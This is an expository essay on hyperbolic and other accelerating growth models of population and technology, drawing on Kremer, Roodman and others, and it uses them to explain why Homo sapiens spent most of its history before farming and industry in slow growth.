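# Hyperbolic growth models and the long delay before human dominance

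## The long delay and the arithmetic of accelerating growth

Hyperbolic growth models are equations in which population, or economic output, grows faster the larger it already is. Economists, physicists and demographers have used them since 1960, mostly to project the world's population or economy. The models also bear on why humans took so long to dominate the planet. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, farming began about 12,000 years ago, and industry began about 250 years ago. For about 96% of its existence, the species lived entirely by foraging, in small numbers, and did not visibly dominate the planet. If the human population grew hyperbolically, a delay that long needs no special cause, because a hyperbolic curve stays nearly flat for most of its course.

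### The dates and the puzzle

The oldest fossils now assigned to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin* (2017) dates them to 315,000 ± 34,000 years ago. Until then, the oldest known human fossils were East African and about 195,000 years old, according to Bower's *Oldest known Homo sapiens fossils come from northern Africa, studies claim*.

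The usual starting point for population is a table that the economist Michael Kremer compiled from older estimates for *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The population and growth figures below come from that paper, and the doubling times are calculated from its growth rates. The earliest figures are little better than informed guesses.

| Date | People (millions) | Growth per year in the period that follows | Doubling time at that rate |
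|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.0004% | 158,000 years |
| 10,000 BC (farming begins) | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,400 years |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| 1750 (industry begins) | 720 | 0.45% | 155 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |

The world population had reached 8.06 billion by 2023, according to the World Bank data used in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025).

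The top two rows are puzzling because the people in them had large brains. Scerri, Thomas and colleagues (2018) point out in *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* that the Jebel Irhoud skulls had faces much like ours and held brains within today's range of volume. Yet after roughly 290,000 years their descendants numbered about four million, fewer than live in one large city now.

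Some explanations of the delay hold that a necessary trait arrived late. One candidate is the shape of the brain, which became modern later than its volume. The Jebel Irhoud braincases are long, whereas ours are round, and Scerri and colleagues place the full set of modern skull features only between about 100,000 and 40,000 years ago. Another candidate is language. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman starts his main data series at 10,000 BCE, partly because the earlier numbers are so conjectural and partly because he dates the evolution of language to 40,000–50,000 years ago. If the delay should be counted from the evolution of language, it shrinks to less than 40,000 years.

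The other answer, that nothing was missing, is based on how different kinds of growth behave.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays fixed. Write P for population, t for time and k for the growth rate:

dP/dt = kP

The left side is the number of people added per year, which is proportional to the number already there. The solution is P = P₀e^(kt), where P₀ is the starting population. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/k years. An epidemic in which cases double every week is growing exponentially, even in later weeks when the number of new cases is much larger.

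Almost all of the growth in human population between 300,000 BC and 1750 came near the end of that period. If population had grown at a constant rate from one million to 720 million, it would have doubled about every 32,000 years and passed 550 million by the time farming began, over a hundred times Kremer's figure for that time.

Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors also gave a theoretical reason in 1960 to doubt that human populations naturally grow at a constant rate, which Roodman retells in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). If two separate populations each grow at 1% a year, their total also grows at 1% a year. Exponential growth therefore requires no contact between the members of a population, who could be bacteria in two separate dishes. But people copy one another's inventions and compete for the same land, so a human population's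 growth rate ought to depend on its size.

### Hyperbolic growth

The simplest way to build in such a dependence is to let the growth rate itself rise in proportion to population. If the growth rate is aP, with a a constant, the number of people added each year is

dP/dt = aP²

This equation is easy to solve by following 1/P instead of P. The rate of change of 1/P is −(dP/dt)/P², which here equals −a. So 1/P falls by the same amount every year:

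1/P = 1/P₀ − at

Because 1/P falls at a steady pace, it reaches zero T = 1/(aP₀) years after the start, and P becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

The doubling times follow from the same line. When the population doubles, 1/P falls to half its starting value, which takes half of the time T. The next doubling halves 1/P again and takes half of the remaining time, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before it.

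Suppose a population's first doubling takes 100,000 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time stays below 200,000 years, however many doublings there are. The first four take 187,500 years, or 94% of that limit, and leave the population at 16 times its starting size. All the later doublings, which take the population from a few million to billions, must fit into the remaining 12,500 years.

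Those numbers don't match history in detail and weren't meant to, but they show how a process whose rules never change can seem to make no progress for nearly all of its duration.

### The scale exponent

Growth need not accelerate at exactly that pace. The general form, which Roodman uses, is

growth rate = s × level^B

where s is a constant and the level can be population or output. B is the scale exponent, and it measures how strongly size feeds back on growth. With B = 0 the level drops out and growth is exponential. With B = 1 the growth rate is proportional to the level, as in the example above. Any B above zero gives hyperbolic growth.

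The solution works the same way as before, except that level^(−B) is now the quantity that falls in a straight line. Doubling the level multiplies both that quantity and the time remaining by 2^(−B), so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. That ratio is one half for B = 1 and about 68% for B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for gross world product (the total yearly output of the world economy) since 10,000 BCE.

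A smaller B makes the curve less lopsided. The table starts both cases with a first doubling of 100,000 years.

| Size compared with the start | Years gone, B = 1 | Share of total time | Years gone, B = 0.55 | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 32% |
| 4 times | 150,000 | 75% | 168,000 | 53% |
| 8 times | 175,000 | 88% | 215,000 | 68% |
| 16 times | 187,500 | 94% | 247,000 | 78% |
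| 1,024 times | 199,800 | 99.9% | 309,000 | 98% |
| No limit | 200,000 | 100% | 315,000 | 100% |

With B = 0.55, the level is already about 155 times its starting size when 94% of the time has passed. The slow phase is still long, but more growth happens during it, so the value of B matters to anyone using the equation to explain the delay.

The time left also equals 1 divided by the product of B and the present growth rate, so an economy growing at 1% a year with B = 0.5 has 200 years left. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives the same figure, and its estimates for world output correspond to a B between 0.5 and 0.75. Population data tend to give a higher B. In Kremer's table, population rises about 3,000-fold between the first row and the last while its growth rate rises about 4,600-fold, which puts B close to 1, although the steps in between are uneven. *A Compact Mathematical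 Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) likewise gives a B of 1 for population between 1 and 1973 CE and a B of 0.5 for output.

These differences have caused some confusion. Ben Garfinkel, who doubts the whole pattern, defined the "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis" in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) as a growth rate proportional to size, or B = 1. Roodman objected in the discussion below the post of the same name that what matters is whether B is above zero, since any positive value produces acceleration and a singularity. He is right that the sign of B matters, since any positive value helps explain the delay, but the table shows that how much of the delay it explains depends on the size of B.

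### Acceleration without a singularity

Growth is super-exponential whenever its percentage rate keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is only one kind of super-exponential growth, though writers on the subject often treat the two as the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a counterexample in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level instead of a power of it. Each doubling then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, and the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times has no upper limit, so the level eventually passes every bound but never reaches infinity.

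Any kind of accelerating growth starts slowly. A long period of slow growth followed by rapid growth is therefore evidence that the growth rate rose, but much weaker evidence that it rose as a power of size, as hyperbolic models assume.

No one expects an actual infinity either. The Slate Star Codex blog essay *1960* gives a toy case in which a population of 100 million in 1 CE takes a thousand years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. The population reaches 1.6 billion in 1875 and infinity by 2000. In the last two years before that date, it would have to double in less than a year, and women cannot bear children at that rate. Ord compares such singularities to those in physics, where some neglected factor must take over before the singularity is reached. A hyperbola can still describe growth before that point well, and because the curve climbs so steeply near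 its end, a fit that holds for a limited time can cover an enormous range of sizes.

### Why the curve looks flat and then vertical

If the B = 1 example is plotted on ordinary axes, from one million people to eight billion, on a chart 20 centimetres wide and tall, the line rises by only 0.4 of a millimetre in the first 187,500 years. That is about the thickness of a pencil stroke, and those years take up almost 19 centimetres of the chart's width. The line passes the halfway height with 50 years left, one-twentieth of a millimetre from the right-hand edge. The chart looks like a very long period without growth followed by a sudden break.

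Yet the equation contains no such moment, and where the curve appears to bend depends on the choice of axes. When B = 1, the time remaining is always twice the current doubling time, whether there are four million people or four billion. Someone who drew the chart at an earlier date, with the vertical axis scaled to the population of the day, would see the same long flat stretch and sudden rise at the end.

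Two changes to the chart make a hyperbolic growth curve straight. The first is to space the vertical axis by multiples, so that one million, ten million and a hundred million are equally far apart. This makes exponential growth a straight line, but hyperbolic growth still bends upwards. The second is to measure time backwards from the singularity and space the horizontal axis in the same way, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years remaining are equally far apart. Hyperbolic growth is now a straight line, because the level is proportional to the time remaining raised to the power −1/B. Each tenfold cut in the time remaining multiplies the level by 10 if B = 1, and by about 66 if B = 0.55.

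Roodman plotted gross world product this way and found that the points lie close to a line, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions showing up only as small deviations. The picture is striking partly because of the axes. The delay takes up 96% of the width on an ordinary time axis, but less than a third on a logarithmic axis that runs from 300,000 years to 10 years before the end. One also has to choose the end date before drawing the chart. Yakovenko objects to such charts for this reason and prefers to plot 1/P against ordinary time, where a hyperbola with B = 1 is a straight line and no date has to be chosen in advance.

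### Why size should feed growth

So far this section has only described a curve. The curve is worth taking seriously as history because two fairly ordinary assumptions about people lead to an equation of this type.

The first concerns ideas. Only one family can use a plough at a time, but a million hunters can use a better way of fixing a stone point to a spear as easily as ten can. Economists call this property nonrivalry. Roodman quotes Thomas Jefferson, who compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another, which doesn't dim the first. Kremer argues that because inventing something takes the same resources however many people will use it, a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve its technology faster.

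The other assumption is the Malthusian constraint, after Thomas Malthus. Slate Star Codex illustrates it with an island whose coconuts can feed 100 people. If the islanders learn to grow twice as many coconuts, more of their children survive, and soon there are 200 islanders, each as poor as before. In a world like this, better technology increases the population but hardly raises incomes. Roodman uses the same assumption to estimate world output in 10,000 BCE, multiplying four million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, to get $1.6 billion.

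Together, the two assumptions make a loop in which ideas raise output, output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. In Kremer's simplest version, the loop makes the population growth rate proportional to population, which corresponds to B = 1.

On the accelerating-growth reading of the delay, people were inventing things and multiplying from the beginning, but there were so few of them that growth was too slow to notice. Farming and industry came when they did because this growth had by then become fast.

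The hypothesis Garfinkel set out to test covers only the period since farming began. Explaining the long delay before human dominance requires extending the hyperbolic curve back another 290,000 years, into the period with the worst data.

### What would count against it

Zero growth before farming would be the most damaging finding for the hyperbolic model. In an equation where size alone sets the growth rate, a population that has stopped growing never starts again, so something outside the equation must have restarted growth. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends continuous acceleration, accepted in his reply to Garfinkel that the continuous story is in trouble if growth before farming was zero and not just small. He thought it was probably slow but above zero. The difference is hard to observe, because at the rate in the first row of Kremer's table, a world of one million people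 gains four or five people a year.

A constant positive growth rate would also be hard to reconcile with the hyperbolic reading, which requires the rate to have risen throughout. Yakovenko finds that population grew roughly exponentially, meaning at a nearly constant rate, between 10,000 and 3000 BCE.

A noisy process will have some centuries of unusually fast growth by chance, and a sudden jump in growth does not refute the loop if it came from earlier inventions made by a growing population. It does refute the loop if the cause was unrelated to population size, such as a change in climate or a genetic change in the brain. Garfinkel argues that the rise in growth rates around the Industrial Revolution could just as well have been a one-off transition, and that there is very little evidence of a long trend leading up to it. But the jump that matters for explaining the delay is the start of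 farming, because most of the delay had passed by then.

The loop also fails if larger populations do not invent more. The assumption that they do is the easiest part of the loop to test, because it can be checked against societies that lost touch with one another. If an exponentially growing population splits into two halves that never meet, each half keeps growing at the old rate, whereas each half of a hyperbolic population with B = 1 grows at half the old rate because it has only half the inventors to learn from. Small societies cut off for thousands of years should therefore have fallen behind large ones, and the smallest should have fallen furthest behind.

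## How population and ideas can drive each other

The prediction that isolated societies should fall behind comes from Kremer's 1993 growth model. Its three equations, for output, population and ideas, each rest on a claim about how people live. Some of these claims suit farmers better than foragers, which matters because people were foragers for nearly all of the delay.

### Output depends on people and land

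Kremer writes the total output of an economy, Y, as

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, p is the number of people and T is the amount of land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − α is land's share of output, roughly what a landlord could charge as rent. Kremer thinks one third is a generous estimate of that share. Landlords usually take less than half of a sharecropper's harvest, and even in very poor economies people spend part of their time preparing food, making clothes and building shelter.

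With a land share of one third, doubling the population on the same land raises output by only 59%, so income per person falls by 21%. Technology differs because ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same idea at once. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* points out that duplicating every factory and worker would double output without any new ideas. In Kremer's equation, doubling technology alone doubles output, and doubling both people and technology on the same land multiplies it by about 3.2.

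Technology here means everything that affects how much a society gets out of its inputs, including institutions and culture. Roodman points out in the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that economists use the word this way. A custom of sharing meat after a hunt would count as technology if it kept more people alive.

### Population follows technology

If T is fixed and set to 1, income per person is A/p^(1−α). Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income is above some level ȳ and shrinks whenever income is below it. For any level of technology, only one population size gives exactly that income:

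p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With a land share of one third, the exponent is 3. A 10% improvement in technology then supports 33% more people, and doubling technology supports eight times as many. The effect is so large because the extra people also work and produce part of the food they need.

The income ȳ is the level at which births and deaths balance. It can be higher than bare survival requires, and Kremer allows it to vary with people's incentives to raise children. His simple model also assumes that population reaches its new level immediately. This is false, but it matters little when technology changes so slowly that population has hundreds of generations to grow.

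The assumption that land is fixed is harder to justify, because people spread out of Africa and across most of the world during the delay. In this model, doubling the inhabited land would double the population without any new ideas. Kremer suggests the settlement of new land, along with biological evolution, as a possible reason why population before 200 BC seems to have grown faster than its size alone would imply.

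### Ideas follow population

The third equation closes the loop:

growth rate of A = g·p

The constant g is research productivity, meaning how much one person adds to the growth of technology. The equation assumes that a person's inventiveness doesn't depend on population size, so twice as many people have twice as many chances to invent something. It also assumes that each invention improves technology by a certain percentage rather than a fixed amount, so the same invention adds more when technology is already advanced.

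To claim that nothing was missing is to say that g stayed the same while p rose. Kremer extends this assumption back to *Homo erectus*. His main data begin a million years ago, and he reasons that the model should apply to this earlier species because it made tools. Someone who thinks the late arrival of language or a rounder brain ended the delay believes instead that g rose.

The equation also depends on people sharing what they find, although they can do so slowly. Kremer treats the whole world as one population because fire, iron tools and the domestic dog had thousands of years to spread. He points out that Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because Belgians use technology invented elsewhere.

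Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, points out that inventions made in one isolated group do not benefit the others. The p in Kremer's equation should therefore be the number of people in contact with one another, directly or through a chain of neighbours. Korotayev does not insist that such a network existed 15,000 years ago. If most foragers rarely heard of inventions made a few hundred kilometres away, their p was well below the number of people alive.

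### Putting the steps together

By the population equation, p is proportional to A raised to the power 1/(1−α). Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Replacing the growth rate of technology with g·p gives

growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)]·p

This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale exponent of B = 1.

The equations also imply that early technological progress would have been very slow. At a land share of one third, technology grows a third as fast as population. Kremer's population figures then imply that technology took about 7,000 years to improve by 1% in the period after 300,000 BC, and about seven years in the period after 1750. These rates are calculated from the population figures using the model, so they are not independent evidence.

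Korotayev uses an even more compact version with no output or land in it. He writes N for population and K for knowledge:

dN/dt = a(bK − N)N

dK/dt = cNK

Here bK is the number of people the earth can support with the knowledge available at the time. Population grows towards that limit, and people raise the limit by adding to knowledge. If population catches up quickly, N stays close to bK and the two equations reduce to dN/dt = cN², which again means B = 1.

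### Where the parts came from

Kremer built the model from older ideas. The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everyone can use, and Julian Simon developed the argument in books published in 1977 and 1981. Kenneth Arrow in 1962 and Paul Romer in 1990 made the point that an invention costs the same to develop however many people use it, and Romer's paper made nonrivalry central to growth theory.

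In 1965 Ester Boserup proposed another link between population and technology. She argued that when a population outgrows what its current methods can feed, people are forced to invent or adopt new ones, such as farming a plot more intensively. Kremer doubts this because income and the pace of invention rose together over much of history. If need drove invention, people should have put less effort into it as they grew richer. This objection is weaker for the foraging period, when by Kremer's own account incomes hardly changed. The feedback loop between population and ideas can work through either mechanism.

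In 1988 Ronald Lee combined the theories of Malthus and Boserup in a single system of equations, on which Kremer modelled his own. The results differ because Lee made the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of population, while Kremer made it proportional to population itself. In Lee's system, doubling from four million people to eight million therefore adds as much to that growth rate as doubling from four billion to eight billion.

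If population adjusts quickly, its growth rate is also proportional to its logarithm. Write x for the logarithm of p and m for the constant of proportionality. The growth rate of p is the same thing as the yearly change in x, so

dx/dt = m·x

which means that x grows exponentially. Population itself is e^x, an exponential of an exponential. Roodman notes that double exponentials of this kind can grow ever faster but never reach a singularity, and that Kremer's change to the equations brought the singularity back. Lee's version is thus an example of the accelerating but non-hyperbolic growth that Ord describes.

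Growth also accelerates much more gently under Lee's form. In Kremer's table, population rises 720-fold between 300,000 BC and 1750, and its growth rate rises about a thousandfold. Under Lee's form, the increase in the growth rate depends on the population at which the logarithm is zero and progress stops. For the same rise in population, the growth rate increases only about 1.5-fold if that starting point is one person, and about tenfold if it is half a million people.

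### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's simple equation for ideas is only one possibility. He also uses a more general one, which he took from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g·p^λ·A^φ

The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ = 1, a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage each year, as in the simple model. If φ = 0, they improve it by the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. If φ is negative, even the absolute amount shrinks, because people have already found the easy ideas.

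The exponent λ describes how the rate at which people find new ideas depends on the number of people looking for them. At λ = 1, twice as many people find twice as many ideas. λ is below 1 if people duplicate each other's inventions, and above 1 if contact and specialisation make each person more productive. Kuznets inferred the latter effect from the concentration of innovation in cities.

To find B, divide the equation by A:

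growth rate of A = g·p^λ/A^(1−φ)

The population equation, turned round, gives A = ȳ·p^(1−α). Putting this in place of A leaves

growth rate of A = constant × p^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

Population grows at a fixed multiple of this rate, so the scale exponent for population is

B = λ − (1−α)(1−φ)

Suppose population doubles. With λ = 1, twice as many people are looking for ideas. But at a land share of one third, population can double only after technology has improved by 26%, and if φ is below 1, that improvement makes each further percentage gain harder. Growth is hyperbolic if the extra inventors more than make up for the extra difficulty. They have a good chance of doing so, because a 26% improvement in technology doubles the number of inventors.

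The table shows B for several values of φ and of land's share, with λ = 1 throughout.

| Land's share of output | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| One third | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| One half | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.55 |

With Kremer's land share of one third, φ = 0 still gives a singularity, and each doubling of population takes 63% as long as the one before. But at φ = −2.1, which modern American data suggest, the acceleration disappears.

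The 10% row describes an economy with a lot of capital, such as buildings, livestock and equipment, which people can add to as output grows. Kremer shows that in such an economy only land's share holds growth back, because land is the one fixed input. Foragers own little capital because they have to carry it, and a second band hunting in the same valley may add little to the total catch. Land's share was probably higher for foragers than for farmers, so the lower rows may be the better guide to most of the delay.

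### Could ideas multiply without people?

Kremer uses modern evidence to reject an explanation that leaves out population and has inventions lead to further inventions at an ever faster rate. This explanation sets λ = 0 in the general equation, so at a land share of one third, φ would have to be 4 to give B = 1. With φ = 4, a doubling of technology would make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up in this way. Any φ above 1 would make growth speed up by ever larger steps even with a constant population.

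He concludes that φ is at most 1. If the population growth rate was proportional to population, as his regressions suggest, λ must be about 1 or more. In that case, the rising number of people must have caused the acceleration, and adding people cannot have much reduced each person's contribution to new ideas.

Another objection is that populous countries have often been poor and have not led the world in invention. Kremer accepts that poverty may make people less inventive, and gives India and China as examples, but he distinguishes two causes of population growth. If people decide to have more children, income per person falls. At a land share of one third, doubling the population cuts it by 21%, and the total flow of ideas would shrink only if this cut made each person less than half as inventive. If population grows because technology has improved, income per person stays the same. Growth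 from better technology dominates over the very long run, so population and ideas can still drive each other even if a comparison of countries at one date shows no link between them.

### The choice of data decides the sign

The value φ = −2.1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. They compared the growth of research effort with the growth it produced, in individual industries, products and firms and in the economy as a whole. In their best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

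Such figures reveal φ because technology can grow at a steady rate only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the general equation, steady growth requires

(1−φ)/λ = growth rate of research effort ÷ growth rate of technology

For the United States between 1930 and 2015, Bloom and his co-authors estimate this ratio at 3.1, assuming λ = 1, so 1 − φ = 3.1. The choice of λ does not affect the sign of B, because B is positive exactly when the ratio is below 1/(1−α). With a land share of one third, that limit is 3, just below the American figure.

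Kremer had made a similar calculation with a very different result. He took technology to be growing at 2% a year and population at 1%, so the ratio of population growth to technology growth was one half. Assuming B = 1, he then got φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5. The results differ largely because Kremer measured research effort by the size of the population, whereas the later estimate is based on the resources that went into research. Coefficient Giving notes that the share of the workforce doing research rose exponentially during the twentieth century, so population growth greatly understates the growth in research effort. The later measure is therefore better for the modern economy. Kremer's values of φ and λ are also not evidence that B = 1, since he assumed B = 1 to get them.

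Ben Garfinkel made the general point in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's model may no longer be hyperbolic with more recent data for a key parameter. If B were −0.03, population size would have had almost no effect on population growth. The growth rate would have fallen by about a fifth as population rose 720-fold between 300,000 BC and 1750. The loop would still exist, but it could not explain why growth was so much slower in the first 290,000 years than afterwards.

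Defenders of the model can reply that data from chip factories are weak evidence about the Stone Age. Jones fitted a related model to population and income over many thousands of years and settled on φ = 0.5, which gives B = 0.83 for a land share of one third. Roodman's estimate of φ also depends on the period. It is 0.2 when the data start in 10,000 BCE and −1.3 when they start in 1000 CE, though his φ has a slightly different meaning because he treats output, rather than people, as the input to research.

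This reply is reasonable, but it is partly circular. Jones tried several values of φ and kept the one that best matched the long-run record, so his φ is high because growth accelerated. The fit shows only that the loop could have produced the acceleration. An independent estimate would need a measure of how much effort foragers put into new techniques, and no such record exists. Kremer, however, thinks one discovery is more likely to lead to another under systematic science than under tinkering, which would make φ lower in prehistory than it is today.

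Coefficient Giving instead defends the model by pointing to land's share. Even with φ = −2.1, growth is hyperbolic if that share is below about 32%, and Kremer's estimate of one third was already high. A share that low is plausible for a farming society with ploughs and cattle, but much less so for foragers. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the conclusion that Bloom and his co-authors drew from the modern data.

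Garfinkel adds a thought experiment, which he admits is a little unfair. He imagines the world of 10,000 BC on a much larger Earth, with as many people as there are now. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, these billions of foragers would improve their technology faster than we do, because they would have just as many inventors and far easier discoveries left to make. He finds it hard to believe that population size matters so much and that schools, writing, energy sources and institutions matter so little. The equations do imply that the foragers would progress faster, as long as g is the same for both populations, and the example shows how heavily the model relies on that one constant. A defender could let g rise with writing and schooling, but then population would no longer be the whole explanation.

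### How the acceleration ends

In the simple model, population rises for ever and income stays fixed, neither of which fits the past two centuries. Kremer's fuller version lets population respond gradually, with a growth rate that depends on income. Growth is zero at ȳ and rises with income as people can feed more of their children. Above some higher income it falls again, because richer parents have fewer children. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including the rising value of parents' time, longer education and better wages for women.

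Income must now rise gradually, because population can keep pace with technology only if people are slightly better off than ȳ, and the faster technology improves, the better off they have to be. Suppose, for illustration, that population growth rises evenly from zero to 2% a year as income goes from ȳ to twice ȳ. The growth rate that Kremer gives for the period after 10,000 BC then requires an income only 0.2% above ȳ, which is too little to notice. The rate after 1750 requires an income 22% above ȳ.

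Invention can therefore continue steadily while incomes stay flat. Kremer criticizes some growth models for treating most of history as stagnation, even though people invented the wheel, the plough and the compass during that time.

Eventually population can no longer keep up with technology. If population cannot grow by more than 2% a year, and each 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people, then technology growing faster than about 0.67% a year must make people richer. Once incomes rise far enough, birth rates begin to fall and population growth slows. In this account, the acceleration itself causes the demographic transition. In biologists' models of animal populations, by contrast, growth slows because food runs out.

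If φ = 1, the growth rate of technology keeps rising as long as population grows. If φ is below 1, it settles at λn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of population, and falls towards zero if population stops growing.

Coefficient Giving dates the break in rich countries to about 1880, when birth rates began to fall despite rising incomes. From then on, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. The report argues that this change, rather than the growing difficulty of finding ideas, ended the acceleration. It argues this because, for any φ between 0.5 and −2, growth in models of this type accelerates as long as extra output leads to more people and is steady once it does not. The argument is convincing for the upper part of that range, but near −2 it depends on land's share of output being no higher than about one third.

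## Models in which the slow phase is a trap or a separate stage

In Kremer's equations, people never forget what they have learned, and the same rules hold from the Stone Age to the twentieth century. Other economists have built models that drop one of these assumptions. If people can lose knowledge, a small population might never grow at all. If a new way of living or producing takes over once technology reaches a certain point, the slow phase was a separate stage rather than the flat early part of a single growth curve.

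### Adding loss to the loop

The simplest way to include forgetting is to subtract a constant from the hyperbolic equation:

growth rate = s × level^B − d

The constant d is the percentage that would disappear each year if people added nothing new. Roodman solves an equation of this form, and the outcome depends on whether the starting level is above or below a threshold:

threshold = (d/s)^(1/B)

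At the threshold, gains equal losses. If the level is above the threshold, its growth accelerates to a singularity. A level below the threshold falls towards zero, because each decline reduces the gains further. If the level is population and B = 1, the threshold is d/s people, the number whose inventions just make up for what everyone forgets.

A population just above the threshold grows very slowly at first, so forgetting could in principle explain the delay. The equation also gives the length of such a delay. With B = 1, a population that starts at r times the threshold reaches its singularity after

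(1/d) × ln(r/(r − 1)) years

The table applies this formula to two rates of loss. The last column compares the result with the same equation when d is zero.

| Starting size | Years to singularity, loss of 0.1% a year | Years to singularity, loss of 0.001% a year | Compared with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the threshold | 690 | 69,000 | 1.4 times as long |
| 10% above it | 2,400 | 240,000 | 2.6 times as long |
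| 1% above it | 4,600 | 462,000 | 4.7 times as long |
| 0.1% above it | 6,900 | 691,000 | 6.9 times as long |

Roodman uses a loss rate of 0.1% a year for technology in his simulations. At that rate, a delay of 300,000 years would require a starting population within about one part in 10^130 of the threshold, which is absurd. Forgetting can account for a delay of that length only if people lose knowledge about a hundred times more slowly, or roughly 1% every thousand years. Even then, it mostly lengthens a delay the loop would have produced anyway.

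The simulations have four inputs: technology, capital, population and people's skills. Each input grows when people reinvest output in it and otherwise decays, technology by 0.1% a year, population and skills by 2%, and capital by 3%. In both runs population starts at 1, in arbitrary units. The other three inputs all start at 0.03107 in one run and 0.03117 in the other, a difference of about a third of one percent. At the lower value, decay outpaces reinvestment and the economy never takes off, while at the higher value the economy barely changes for a very long time and then grows explosively around 1800.

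Roodman picked the higher value to produce the date, so the date is not a prediction. But the runs show that fixed rules can lead to either outcome from almost the same starting point.

He also shows that a stationary economy of this kind is unstable under most plausible assumptions. With his example values, it is unstable if φ, on his output-based definition, is above −9. American data since 1930 give a φ of about −3 on the same definition.

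This instability makes the threshold a poor explanation of the whole delay. Plagues, droughts and good centuries would keep pushing a population near the threshold up or down, so it is unlikely to have stayed there for some 10,000 generations. A population that fell below the threshold would have died out unless luck brought it back above. Many small groups presumably did die out, but the species survived.

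### How people forget

*Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times* (Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav, 2008) proposes a more detailed mechanism for how people lose techniques than a constant loss rate. Before printing and widespread literacy, most technical knowledge existed only in the heads of the people who used it, and they passed it on by practising it.

In the model, each technique has a fixed running cost, so it is profitable only if enough people buy what it produces. When an epidemic or a drought shrinks the market, producers drop some of their techniques. Nobody teaches a technique that nobody uses, so it is lost after one generation of disuse. After the shock, the population grows back only as far as the remaining techniques allow. It recovers fully only once people rediscover or replace the techniques they lost.

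Aiyar and colleagues' main example of technology being lost as population fell is Europe after the collapse of the Western Roman Empire. The population fell to nearly half its earlier size and did not recover until after 1000. Roman builders had used ready-made fired bricks to build the Baths of Caracalla, 228 metres long, in five years. North of the Alps, builders apparently stopped using fired brick in about the fifth century and did not resume until the twelfth. They also lost the recipe for Pozzolana cement, a mortar that hardens under water, until the early thirteenth century. Aiyar and colleagues also cite Tasmania and Easter Island. The Easter Islanders lost their writing system and the ability to build seaworthy boats after their population fell to about a third of its earlier size.

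These cases show that people forgot useful knowledge. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the fall of an empire disrupts many things besides the market for bricks. The losses were also regional. Scholars in the Islamic world preserved much of the Greek medical knowledge that western Europe had lost, and Europeans later learned it from them. Foragers in thinly connected bands may have had more trouble finding a neighbour who still knew a technique their own band had forgotten.

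In this model, unlike Roodman's, a population that shrinks always recovers eventually, but it never takes off. To keep the model simple, Aiyar and colleagues assume that running costs rise with the number of techniques in use, so the population settles at a size that depends on the amount and quality of the land. Without this assumption, population and technology would grow steadily at a rate set by the arrival of new ideas. This kind of forgetting explains setbacks that last for centuries. It could explain a much longer delay only if new shocks kept arriving before people had recovered from the last one.

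The same paper cites Baker's 2007 comparison of 186 indigenous cultures, which found that a 10% denser population raises technology by 5%, while 10% better technology supports a 7% denser population. These figures describe how much technology a population of a given density ends up with. If they were the whole feedback loop, an initial 10% improvement in technology would lead to a further 3.5%, then 1.2%, and growth would level off at a total of about 15% rather than run away. In Kremer's model, however, population sets the pace of invention, so even a small population keeps adding to what it knows.

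### When education becomes worth more than extra children

Economists designed most stage models to explain the Industrial Revolution, so these models treat nearly everything before it as one slow stage. Roodman considers "unified growth theory" perhaps the most comprehensive of them. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997) builds the theory around parents' choice between having many uneducated children and having fewer educated ones. Parents care about their children's total earning power, but raising a child takes time, and educating the child takes more.

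Education is worth more when technology changes faster. The economist Theodore Schultz argued in 1964 that children learn all they need by watching their parents when farming methods stay the same, but when methods change quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date and children who can judge new methods do better. In the model, parents therefore give their children no schooling until technological change passes a certain rate. Beyond that rate, parents respond to faster change by choosing more schooling and fewer children.

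Technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated. While the population is small, technology improves too slowly for schooling to be worthwhile, and only Kremer's loop operates.

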